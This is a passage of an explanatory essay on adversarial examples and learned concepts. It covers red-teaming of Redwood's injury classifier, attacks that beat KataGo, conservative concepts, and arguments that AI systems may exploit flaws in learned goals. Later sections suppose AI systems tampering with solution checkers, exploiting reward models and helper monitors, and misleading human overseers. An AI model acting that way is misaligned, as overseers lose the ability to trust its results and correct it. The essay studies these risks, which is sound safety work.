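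There is good evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision. Besides the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, Reznik and colleagues cite work in which researchers designed pictures to control the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Pictures designed with adversarially trained networks had stronger effects. These experiments measure different things from those on controversial pictures, which may explain why the results seem hard to reconcile.

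In Labov's experiment with cups, people agreed that widening a vessel makes it more like a bowl, but they switched from "cup" to "bowl" at different widths. Similarly, the same changes to a picture can move both a person and a robust classifier from "dog" toward "cat", but one may need more change than the other before switching. Gaziv's factor of two is a difference in how much change is needed. The controversial pictures show a deeper disagreement, because people were often certain of one answer while the classifier gave high confidence to another.

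Distance from the training photographs probably explains much of this. BigGAN's strange mixtures lie far outside the budget around each photograph, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the classifier's answers. Gaziv's pictures also went beyond that budget, but they started from photographs and followed changes that the robust network had learned to treat as meaningful.

The correspondence may also hold for some kinds of feature and not others. *MAME*, which used people's responses to search for different pictures that look the same to them, found that its model matched people better in high-level features than in low-level processing. This is possibly because the first filters in ResNet-50 cover only 7 by 7 pixels and don't pick up coarse patterns.

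### Reliance on shape

If robustness isn't enough, developers can try to make classifiers use the features that people use. Much of this work concerns shape and texture. Given a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, most people call it a cat, while many classifiers call it an elephant. Researchers measure shape bias as the share of answers that follow shape, out of all answers that follow either shape or texture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) gives these figures:

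| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People, on average | 96% |
| Individual people | 92% to 99% |
| Imagen | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Parti | 92% |

The last three are image generators that the researchers used as classifiers. All three relied on shape more than the previous record holder, ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion weights. They were also smaller and trained on less data, so a network doesn't need to be that large to rely on shape much as people do.

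Shape may also help explain which perturbations affect people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network, the type used in transformers. On a similar test, their shape biases were 41.7% and 46.9%, respectively. When people saw one altered picture from each network and chose which looked more like the target class, they clearly preferred pictures from the self-attention network. That network's changes followed the edges of objects more closely. But when people judged each network's pictures separately, the rates at which they gave the expected answer, 51.5% and 52.5%, didn't differ reliably.

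A classifier that relies on shape as much as people do doesn't necessarily have the same concepts. The test for shape bias uses only pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and records only which of the two the classifier's answer matches. A good plastic sandwich has the right shape, so a classifier that relied on shape alone would accept it as a sandwich. A person might reject it because of the dull shine of the plastic, which is closer to texture than to shape.

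### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like, and then works out which class best accounts for the picture in front of it. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / Σₖ *p*(*x* | *k*) *p*(*k*),

where *p*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of producing picture *x* for class *y*, and *p*(*y*) is how common the class is. With a diffusion model, a program can estimate this by adding noise to the picture and checking which class name helps the model remove it best.

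This approach did well on controversial pictures. When Golan and colleagues made pictures that a generative digit classifier and an ordinary one labelled differently, people could almost always recognise a digit, and they read it as the generative classifier did. Across the whole experiment, with 30 people and 720 controversial pictures, a generative classifier predicted people's judgements best. For CIFAR-10's small photographs, the best model combined the generative and ordinary approaches. None of the models fully explained people's answers.

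Generative classifiers also seem to rely less on accidental features of the training set. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested them on five datasets in which a feature that predicts the label in training fails on some or all of the test pictures. They did better than ordinary classifiers on those pictures in all five datasets, and on pictures like the training set in three.

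This is probably because a generator has to account for the whole picture, so a faint clue is only a small part of what it learns. But Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, because a generator that had learned the bakery's faint ridges perfectly would rely on them as heavily as an ordinary classifier does.

Static can fool a generative classifier too. Suppose a picture of static has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ under "cat" and 10⁻⁹² under "dog", and these are the only two classes. If they are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "cat" a probability of 99%. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a generative one also computes the two tiny probabilities, so its makers could have it reject any picture that is too unlikely under every class. That would address the forced choice if the generator's probabilities are still meaningful for pictures so unlike photographs. Reznik and colleagues consider generative training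 promising but note that nobody has tested whether it makes a classifier's boundaries more like people's at the scale of ImageNet.

### Training on people's similarity judgements

Developers can also collect information about people's concepts that class labels leave out. One method is to show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. From the answers, a program can adjust how similar a network makes each pair of pictures. Suppose the network gives a sandwich and a hamburger a similarity of 2, and either of them and a shoe a similarity of 0. If the chance of picking a pair as the most alike follows the softmax, the shoe is the odd one out with a probability of

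*e*² / (*e*² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79.

If people nearly always pick the shoe as the odd one out, training will raise the similarity between the hamburger and the sandwich or lower their similarities to the shoe. A label would only mark the hamburger as not a sandwich, the same as the shoe, without showing that the hamburger is closer to one.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) work on bringing networks' representations closer to people's. Abstraction levels matter because people can compare two breeds of dog, a dog and a cat, or an animal and a vehicle, and a network might match them on one kind of comparison but not another.

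Similarity judgements fit the graded categories that Rosch and Hampton studied better than yes-or-no labels do. But they don't fix a boundary, since two people can agree that a hot dog is more like a sandwich than a shoe is and still disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Like ordinary labels, they also don't cover unfamiliar pictures if people only judge ordinary photographs. A network trained on them could place every familiar object correctly relative to the others and still place a patch of static next to the sandwiches. Controversial pictures could help, because a search for disagreements between two trained networks finds unfamiliar pictures on which people's answers would be informative. Developers could add those answers to the training data and search again.

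## Ruling out edge cases that nobody listed in advance

Searching for pictures that two classifiers label differently and training on people's answers is a form of adversarial training, but it requires more human labelling than the usual form. There, an altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" as long as the change stays within a perturbation budget, so a program can label its own new examples. A sandwich one millimetre wide or a patch of static isn't a tiny change to any labelled photograph, so a person has to label it.

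This makes adding new examples slow. One pass of adversarial training over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs produces 50,000 altered pictures, and a hundred passes produce five million. Judging all five million at six seconds each, the pace of the people who judged the controversial pictures, would take one person about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work.

Unrestricted adversarial examples are adversarial inputs that don't have to stay close to a given example. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest around them. Defenders build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers may submit any picture that people clearly agree shows one or the other. The classifier may decline to label some pictures, but it loses if it is confidently wrong. Requiring people to agree excludes borderline cases, so attackers have to find real edge cases.

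### What random tests can promise

If a classifier fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives, the chance that *n* random inputs reveal no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*np*).

This probability drops to 5% when *np* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So if someone tests *n* random inputs and sees no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table shows how much judging this takes.

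| Failure rate to rule out | Random inputs without a failure | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8,300 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8.3 million hours |

Even a test that finds no failures may not be enough for a widely used system. A developer who has people check 30,000 outputs for failures and finds none can rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a system would still fail 20,000 times in 200 million outputs.

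The bound covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A search can still find failures far too rare for random tests to catch, as it did with the ellipsoid network of Gilmer and colleagues.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train away a whole category of failures, with no limit on how much an input could be changed. A language model read three sentences from a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence described someone being injured, and rejected the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. The classifier failed if it accepted a sentence in which someone was injured.

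They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them. An injury counted only if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and was either new or worse than the story had suggested so far. Even this concept needed a long list of rulings. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes an eight-page document for the people who labelled the sentences. Injuries to vampires, elves and dragons counted, but injuries to zombies and skeletons didn't. As with Waismann's strange cats, ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a damaged skeleton is injured, so somebody had to decide.

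The project started from a classifier trained on fan fiction and went through three rounds of attack.

| Source of training examples | How Redwood obtained them | Number | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stories | A language model continued excerpts from fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attack | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored below 5% | 1,492 | 46% |
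| Paraphrases | GPT-3 reworded the manual examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attack with a tool | Contractors edited stories with automatic suggestions | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool used the gradient of the classifier's output to highlight the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. People then checked whether the edited story still contained an injury.

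For the final tests, Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%. The classifier then rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the stories because the language model could propose another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

On 100,033 random test snippets, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the final classifier missed two injuries. The classifier without any adversarial training also missed two. Results this close can't show which is more reliable, since two misses are compatible with a true rate about three times as high. The attacks did show a difference:

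| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Someone who read random snippets at ten seconds each would need about 140 hours to find one injury that the final classifier missed. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes, which is roughly 300 times faster. Doubling the attacker's time is an improvement, but it would hardly stop a person with a few hours to search, and it would do even less to stop a program.

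### What still got through

Many of the remaining failures were borderline. In one, a woman slits a man's throat and an onlooker remarks that she made hard work of it. In the new sentence, she replies that the onlooker had made it look easy the day before. Her reply only implies that the onlooker had slit another person's throat. Redwood had asked contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury, which encouraged them to write the mildest injuries that still counted.

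Clear failures remained too. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, described one in a later, more critical assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under the username dmz (2022). In the example, a tender scene in a garden leads to a sentence where a man's eyes explode and he dies, followed by a meaningless list of patrol vehicles and secret movements. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. A colleague had found it with the tool in about 40 minutes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the romantic opening and the odd list lower the classifier's estimate because they resemble other genres. The blog also quotes a sentence about a man who sits in his fireplace and lets the flames "lap at his flesh", which the blog's writer almost read as harmless.

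The filter also accepted harmless text that wasn't what people wanted. In one set of proposed continuations to a story about a nuclear bomb, the only one that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. The note contains no injuries, but nobody who wanted the story continued would accept it. This can happen without the language model learning to exploit the filter, because a filter that rejects nearly everything else will select author's notes whenever the model happens to produce them.

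The project aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and according to dmz it fell well short. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random snippets. The classifier, with 304 million parameters, was probably too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. Even when Redwood counted any score of 50% or more as an injury, the classifier missed nearly all the injuries in tool-made examples held back from training. So the longer attack times may show only that the classifier had learned to flag certain signs of tampering.

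The assessment suggests several improvements:

- Reward contractors for obvious injuries, so that training covers the worst failures.
- Retrain after many small batches, so that contractors can't keep using one trick.
- Choose a task in which only a capable model can fail, so that failures don't come from poor reading.

Quintin Pope, a reader of the post, tried the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, which answered wrongly when asked directly but correctly when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood's Nate Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. He was more interested in how easily someone could find failures by attacking the new model with the same tools. That seems the right test for today's much more capable language models too, since they would probably recognise the exploding eyes, but this would be little evidence that they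 could catch sentences written to get past them.

### Go programs that lost to new attacks

The board game Go needs no human judges, because its rules determine who won. Programs also play it far better than people, which should make failures due to poor understanding less likely. Adversarial training without a budget should therefore work in Go if it works anywhere.

In Go, players capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An adversarial program leads KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo treats as safe, then captures the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. The adversarial program loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting this mistake. In effect, KataGo's learned concept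 of a safe group includes rings that a person can see are in danger.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a strong Go program around a transformer to find out whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

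The researchers judged each defence by training new adversaries against it. The adversaries could query the defending program's network but couldn't see its weights or compute gradients. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo was already superhuman with 64 visits.

| Defended program | Fresh attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
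| No defence, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

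The defences worked well against known attacks. In the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was being trained to beat, provided it could search. But most of the new attacks were variations of the earlier attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. To people, these differences are subtle and make the attack no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what KataGo learned from one kind of ring doesn't carry over smoothly to another.

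In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones where it could normally take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The same shape is common in ordinary games and usually harmless, because the rule almost never matters there. KataGo's training games therefore included few examples of the exception.

Some of the results are encouraging for adversarial training. More search reduced the success of several attacks, and the separately trained adversary hardly ever won once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But the attacks still took much less computation than training KataGo had. The gift adversary needed 6% as much, and the last-round adversary 26%. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues propose faster attack methods that would let a defender train against many more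 variations. They also suggest training each program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself.

On 24 recorded games with rings, a later design that combines convolutional and transformer layers reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from about 70% to 24%. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues trained against a fixed attack did well only until they trained a new attack. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adapted from an interview with KataGo's developer, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

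### Conservative concepts

Adversarial training starts with a rule that accepts too much and removes the mistakes that people or programs find. A developer could instead look for a rule that accepts little to begin with. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit these answers:

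| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 1,000 it accepts | Is 7 an instance? | Is 9? | Is 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

A learner designed to pick the simplest rule will choose "odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. If a machine then looks for the largest instance it can write down, it will go far beyond anything in the examples. A rule that only memorises the examples is safe but useless. A conservative concept lies between these two rules. It is fairly simple, covers the known instances and accepts as little else as possible.

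Readers of the article asked whether this is anything new, since many methods already let a developer penalise false positives more than false negatives. One comment proposes a formula along these lines:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity.

This formula doesn't help with the numbers above. All four rules classify the seven labelled numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero and the factor of 100 has no effect. The choice then depends only on the complexity term, which favours "odd numbers". To get a conservative rule, we need a penalty that depends on how many unlabelled cases the rule accepts.

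One way to do this is to assume that the positive examples are random draws from the concept. If the concept has *N* members, any particular sequence of four draws has probability 1/*N*⁴. Among the numbers up to 1,000, the examples are then (500/9)⁴, or about 9.5 million, times more probable under "odd numbers from 3 to 19" than under "odd numbers", because four random odd numbers would very rarely all be below 20. The examples are only (9/7)⁴, or about 2.7, times more probable under the prime rule than under "odd numbers from 3 to 19", so a modest preference for simplicity could decide between those two.

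### The burrito problem

In Arbital's main example, a machine has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The designers show it five good burritos and five things that aren't burritos. If none of the negative examples contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule may not exclude it. The designers could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the machine might then use ricin, and after they add ricin it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative rule could exclude all three, even if nobody had thought of them, because none of the five good burritos contained them.

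This works only if the machine can measure or infer what is in the food, because even a narrow rule based on pictures would accept a poisoned burrito that looks like a safe one.

A simple conservative rule would accept a burrito only if every measured property falls within the range found in the examples. This also rejects many good burritos. If a property varies continuously and the examples are random, a new burrito falls within the range of *n* examples with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). For *d* independent properties, the chance that it passes on all of them is

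((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))ᵈ.

| Number of good examples | Good burritos accepted, with 20 properties |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

With five examples, the machine would reject almost every good burrito. It could ignore some of the properties, but the examples don't show which ones are unimportant. Real properties are often related, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, the machine seems to need a lot of prior knowledge about food to learn from five burritos, as Arbital hopes it can.

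Arbital extends the idea to plans. A machine that plans conservatively would make the burrito as people do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, instead of building it from molecules. If an unusual step seemed much better than the alternatives, the machine could show it to a person first. These precautions would rule out some disasters, but they wouldn't fix a bad goal. A conservative version of Hibbard's smile machine might require real smiles from real, happy people, and Arbital notes that it might then use heroin, an existing drug, to produce them.

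### Strong search inside a narrow rule

A machine that searches for the best instance of a conservative concept could still find a bad one. Suppose the range rule has 20 properties and the machine is designed to minimize cost. It could make a burrito with the least meat, the fewest beans, the driest tortilla, the lowest temperature, and so on, seen in any example. Every property would be within its range, but no example had all these extremes at once. Twenty properties have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of extremes, and five examples can include almost none of them.

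Such a burrito would be poor, but much better than a crumb of one square millimetre. A narrow rule limits how bad the result can be on the properties it measures. It gives less protection when ordinary values combine to cause harm, or when the dangerous property is one nobody measured. Arbital concedes that under strong search, a conservative rule becomes a critical part of the system and must itself have no loopholes.

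One suggestion is that the machine could treat an option as unconservative if it is the only accepted one with some special property that the search was looking for. In the burrito example, this would flag the cheapest acceptable burrito. But any option the machine chooses is special in at least one way, because the machine chose it, so a strict version of this test might reject everything. A developer could avoid this problem by having the machine pick at random among acceptable burritos. It would then rarely pick an extreme one, but it would also lose most of the benefit of searching.

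### Asking when the candidate rules disagree

A machine can act without first settling on one rule. Comments on Arbital's article connect conservative concepts with KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner either gives a reliable answer or outputs "I don't know". The simplest version keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples, answers if they all agree, and otherwise asks a person.

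With the first three rules in the number table, the learner would accept 7 and reject 8 without asking, but it would ask about 9. If the person says no, only the prime rule remains. Each question removes at least one rule, so a learner with *N* candidates asks at most *N* − 1 questions. It makes no mistakes if the right rule is among the candidates and the person answers correctly.

The hard part is choosing the candidate rules. In the earlier example of sandwiches with ten yes-or-no features, 2¹⁰⁰⁴ rules fit twenty labelled items. If the learner keeps all of these rules, they conflict on every unlabelled description, so people have to label all 1,004. Keeping only a few rules reduces the labelling but may discard the right one.

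Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, calls a related approach concept extrapolation. It deals with features that always occurred together in training but don't in a new case. For example, every smile in the training set might have been a curved mouth on a living face, whereas a molecular smiley has only the curve. The machine should detect that the features have separated, form more than one version of the concept, and then work out which version people meant. It could ask a person, but the aim is to extend the concept so that the machine can handle many such cases without asking again.

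| Approach | Response to a sandwich one millimetre wide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative concept | Reject it, because no example was so narrow | Also rejects good but unusual sandwiches |
| Abstention | Give no answer | The machine has to recognise that the case is unfamiliar |
| Asking a person | Show it to the owner | People are slow and can miss hidden faults |
| Concept extrapolation | Separate "bread on both sides" from "enough to eat" and choose between them | The right version may not be among the candidates |

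Image classifiers give some evidence about abstention, and much of it is discouraging. ResNet-50 gave confident labels to pictures of things outside its classes, so a confidence threshold would not have flagged them as unfamiliar. Classifiers with an added class for fooling images rejected many recognisable drawings. The injury classifier's strict threshold worked better on ordinary stories, partly because the language model could always generate another sentence. A kitchen robot can likewise throw away a doubtful sandwich, but a self-driving car that doesn't recognise the object ahead still has to do something.

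Disagreement between classifiers can reveal some unfamiliar inputs. In the 2026 experiment with controversial pictures, 17 robust classifiers agreed only about two-thirds of the time. A system that asked a person whenever two of them disagreed would have asked about many of those pictures. But the researchers had searched for pictures that divide classifiers. An attacker would search for a picture to which all the classifiers give the same wrong answer. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks suggests that such pictures exist.

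People aren't perfect judges of unusual cases either. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.4% of random test snippets but about 10% of the adversarial ones. Some of the adversarial snippets were borderline, so more careful reading could not have settled them.

A machine can still get by with few questions if it needs approval only for what it is about to do. In the earlier example, one option in a million is strange, and every strange option outscores every normal one. A machine that considers ten million sandwiches will find about ten strange ones and rank them at the top. An owner who recognises each of them will reject about ten sandwiches before getting a very good one, and never has to look at the rest. But if the owner can't tell that the top sandwich is strange, they will approve it at the first question.

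## What adversarial examples show about the goals of AI systems

An image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon has no goals. It labels whatever picture it receives and does nothing to get one picture instead of another. Some researchers nevertheless think that adversarial examples show what could go wrong when AI systems pursue goals they have learned from examples. Their argument has roughly these steps:

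1. People give a capable AI system its goal through examples or feedback, so the system has a learned concept of what they want.
2. The learned concept differs from the intended one on some inputs.
3. The system searches widely enough to reach some of those inputs.
4. Some of them score at least as well as anything people would accept.
5. The system therefore brings about things that people didn't mean.

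The system will regularly choose strange inputs only if some of them score higher than normal ones, as in edge instantiation. The conclusion also does not establish how bad the results would be.

Adversarial examples are evidence for the second and fourth steps. They show that a learned concept can pass every ordinary test and still give very high scores to things that people reject. They don't show that AI systems will learn goals or search widely, because with a classifier the attacker has the goal and does the searching.

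Yudkowsky made a version of the argument in a 2018 comment, which Zack Davis quotes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). Yudkowsky expected any function that gradient descent learns from human labels to have "squiggles", odd inputs on which its labels differ from what people intended. He thought a powerful intelligence would be able to find them. Fort more directly compares teaching a machine to recognise objects with teaching it human values. People can't write down how they recognise a tortoise or what they value, so they have to convey both indirectly. The machine then matches people's judgments on typical inputs, and a fixed test measures only that match.

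### Whether AI systems will have learned goals

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that an AI system able to do research on the scale of curing cancer will have to judge outcomes unlike those it was trained on. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to define the task by its outcome. A system that overcomes one unforeseen obstacle after another must have some way to recognise a good outcome when it predicts one. Training can shape this ability only on the outcomes that come up during training, and new research leads to others.

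They also describe how feedback on behaviour can leave a system's goal undetermined. Suppose an AI system solves puzzles, and its trainers penalise it whenever it tampers with the program that checks the solutions. The system may learn to reject tampering, or it may acquire a false belief that tampering doesn't work. It would behave the same way in training in either case, but in the second case it could start tampering once it found out that tampering works.

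Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful systems need the dangerous kinds of goals. A system with a huge number of "if this, then do that" responses could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to tidy houses. Buyers may also prefer such systems. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

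A house-tidying system of this kind would probably fail at the first obstacle its designers hadn't planned for, which is why Barnett and Gillen restrict their claim to difficult research. They seem right that such research requires some pursuit of outcomes. But a scientist can spend a career trying to cure cancer without ranking every possible action by its effect on cancer. So the first step of the argument is plausible for very capable systems, but it doesn't show that they will look for the highest-scoring outcome possible.

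### Whether better training would remove the differences

Davis asks whether Yudkowsky's squiggles are a permanent feature of machine learning. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. If the squiggles came from sloppy fitting, we would expect different networks to make different mistakes, much as two hastily written programs usually have different bugs. The transfer fits better with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that many adversarial examples rely on patterns that do predict the label. Training can in principle make a network stop using such patterns.

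Davis also cites attacks on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had to allow fairly large changes before the attack worked well, and many of the changes then made sense to people. The attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or part of the left side of an 8 to make a 3. Gaziv and colleagues also made animal pictures that misled people as well as networks. Davis takes both results to suggest that better methods may be able to remove the squiggles, but he presents this as an inexpert reading and doesn't claim that the problem is solved.

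Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, had given Yudkowsky a similar answer in 2018. He guessed that classifying every slightly altered photograph correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most photographs correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would have a competitive method without squiggles by the time people were trying to build human-level AI from machine learning.

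Both predictions have been fairly accurate. More data and larger networks have greatly raised robust accuracy, as Christiano would expect. But companies are now trying to build human-level AI, and even the most robust image classifiers still have many adversarial examples. Christiano's guess was about small changes to natural pictures, though, and robust classifiers still often disagreed with people on the stranger pictures that Reznik and colleagues made.

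A comment on Davis's essay raises a further problem. With photographs, adversarial training can be based on the assumption that a tiny change to the image doesn't change the correct label, but that assumption doesn't hold for plans. "Store the bleach in the kitchen" and "store the bleach in the soup" differ by one word, and most people would approve only the first. People would therefore have to judge each altered plan, and they may judge some wrongly.

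### Concepts that many learners share

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has suggested a reason why learned concepts might match human ones without much effort. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads many different kinds of learner to the same concepts. A tree consists of an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the road needs only a few facts to predict how it will affect other things, such as its height and whether it has leaves. Anyone else making such predictions needs much the same facts. A machine that learns about trees should therefore end up with something close to our concept of a tree.

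The hypothesis is plausible for diamonds, which share a crystal structure that explains most of their other properties. It is less clear for sandwiches. A one-millimetre sandwich is unacceptable because of the size of people's mouths and appetites, which a machine could not learn by studying bread alone but could work out if it also learned about people.

Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which shows that separately trained networks converge on similar patterns, including faint ones that people don't use. Perhaps these patterns are natural concepts for a learner that sees only still photographs, and a learner with wider experience would give them less weight. But the language models Shani and colleagues tested had much wider experience, and their word categories still matched people's only moderately well.

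The hypothesis, even if correct, is mainly about the concepts a system uses to describe the world. A system could have a perfect concept of a diamond and still pursue something other than diamonds. Wentworth himself has warned that a roughly correct stand-in for a goal will fail when a powerful system optimises for it.

### Valuing diamonds and valuing a high rating

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that learned evaluators have exploitable errors but denies that every capable system will look for them. He first considers a system in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them by how many diamonds they would produce. If the actor's only goal is a high rating, it has a reason to find plans that fool the grader. Turner thinks a very capable system with this design would fail even at a goal as simple as petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses.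 He takes this as a sign that the design causes the difficulty, rather than the complexity of the goal.

He compares two children. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. As he gets cleverer, he notices flaws in her judgment. For example, she approves of time he spends near his gym teacher because she is fond of the teacher. Eventually he looks for whatever words or actions would get the highest rating. The other child simply wants to work hard and behave well. He also evaluates his plans and sometimes misjudges them, but he has no reason to look for plans that would exploit his mistakes.

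An AI system that valued diamonds in this second way would think about mines, jewellers and crystal growth. Its concept of a diamond might have an edge case, perhaps some cheap crystal that it would wrongly accept. But making that crystal takes different steps from making diamonds, and nothing in the system's experience would lead it to take them.

This seems right about deliberate self-deception, but a system can also reach an edge case without trying to fool anything. Suppose the same money buys one diamond or ten thousand of the cheap crystals, and the system's concept covers both. If it compares ways to get as many "diamonds" as possible, it may find the crystals by ordinary research and rate them as the best option. Barnett and Gillen give a similar example in which an AI system has learned not to let any physical substance from its laboratory affect the outside world, so it sends radio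 signals to outside computers instead. It can find this route just by looking for an alternative to the blocked one, without recognizing it as a loophole.

How often this happens depends on how the system comes up with plans. Image generators show the difference. Suppose a generator trained on photographs of faces produces a picture that would fool a face classifier only once in a trillion tries. If someone generates 10,000 pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that even one of the 10,000 is such a picture is about

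10,000 × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁸,

or one in a hundred million. The winner will almost certainly be a face. If the person instead follows the classifier's gradient through all possible images, the result may be static. The classifier is equally flawed in both cases, but the first search considers only things that resemble faces.

A system that made plans the way the generator draws faces would be much safer than the argument suggests, but it would miss some of the unusual solutions people want capable AI for. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that developers would be glad if a system used a spare server frame to guide cables, but would not want it to take over the world. Nobody had either solution in mind, so restricting the search to familiar plans would exclude both. Allowing the first without the second again requires a good criterion.

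### Helper models that judge other models

Turner's distinction concerns the goals a trained system ends up with. But training often works as a search for high ratings, whatever those goals turn out to be. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and Euan McLean point out that most proposals for making a powerful AI system safe rely on a second AI system, the helper, to train or check it. A reward model is one kind of helper. If the helper has adversarial examples, the main system may exploit them.

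They rated five approaches on how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements.

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Use AI systems to help people judge difficult answers | Medium | High | High |
| Train the system to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
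| Start from an imitator and let it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Use a tool only to inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training an AI system on a reward model's scores is risky because the training rewards anything that raises the score, including outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. A system trained to imitate people has less to exploit, since it is rewarded only for matching what they did, but it won't do much better than they do. An imitator that consults copies of itself can exceed that limit. It has a reason to avoid questions that would confuse the copies, but one bad answer could spread through the rest of the reasoning.

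An inspection tool doesn't produce a training signal, so a system has less opportunity to learn how to fool it. But if developers keep adjusting the system until the tool finds no faults, they are selecting for systems that pass the inspection, and some of those may have faults the tool can't detect.

Human feedback during training can correct a reward model's errors, but the main system may find new errors faster than people can respond, or it may learn to mislead them. The story-writing models of Raychev and colleagues got worse as training against a learned judge continued, which is a mild form of the problem.

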